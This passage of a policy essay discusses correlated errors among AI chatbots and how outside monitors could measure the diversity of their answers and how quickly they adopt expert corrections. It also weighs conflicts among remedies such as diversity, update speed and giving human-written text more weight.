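Pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared almost as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least. When difference was measured by compression, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar ones. That relationship was still fairly weak after the researchers controlled for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, so monitors should measure shared errors directly where the right answers are known. The number of companies or distinct claims could be high even while models kept making the same mistakes.

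Monitors could also measure how quickly models adopt corrections. They could list recommendations that experts have reversed, put neutral questions about them to the main chatbots every week, and publish how long each chatbot took to change its answer. They would have to keep part of the list secret, or companies could update only the listed answers. A Cosmos grantee is building the Anti Lethe Machine, a ledger of how AI answers change over time, which could supply the records. These tests would not measure how quickly experts discover their mistakes.

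### Where the remedies conflict

Slow updating weakens the feedback loop but delays corrections. A fast route for corrections would solve this, but a captured agency would use the same route. Variety also delays corrections. Three large companies can change their answers about peanuts within days, whereas sixteen specialised models with small budgets would take longer, and some might never change.

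Giving AI-written text less weight could also preserve old mistakes. If experts reversed a recommendation today, AI would help write many of the articles announcing the change, while the old advice would remain in decades of text by people. A developer who trusted human writing more would then favour the advice experts had just abandoned. Web search could make up for this, but only if the chatbot gave the new pages more weight than its training.

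The two measures monitors would use, diversity of answers and speed in adopting corrections, also conflict. A model that keeps giving the old peanut advice after everyone else has dropped it adds diversity but is slow to adopt a correction. Monitors could avoid this conflict by measuring diversity on open questions and speed on settled ones. They would then need a list of settled questions, which in 2003 would probably have included the peanut advice that was later dropped.
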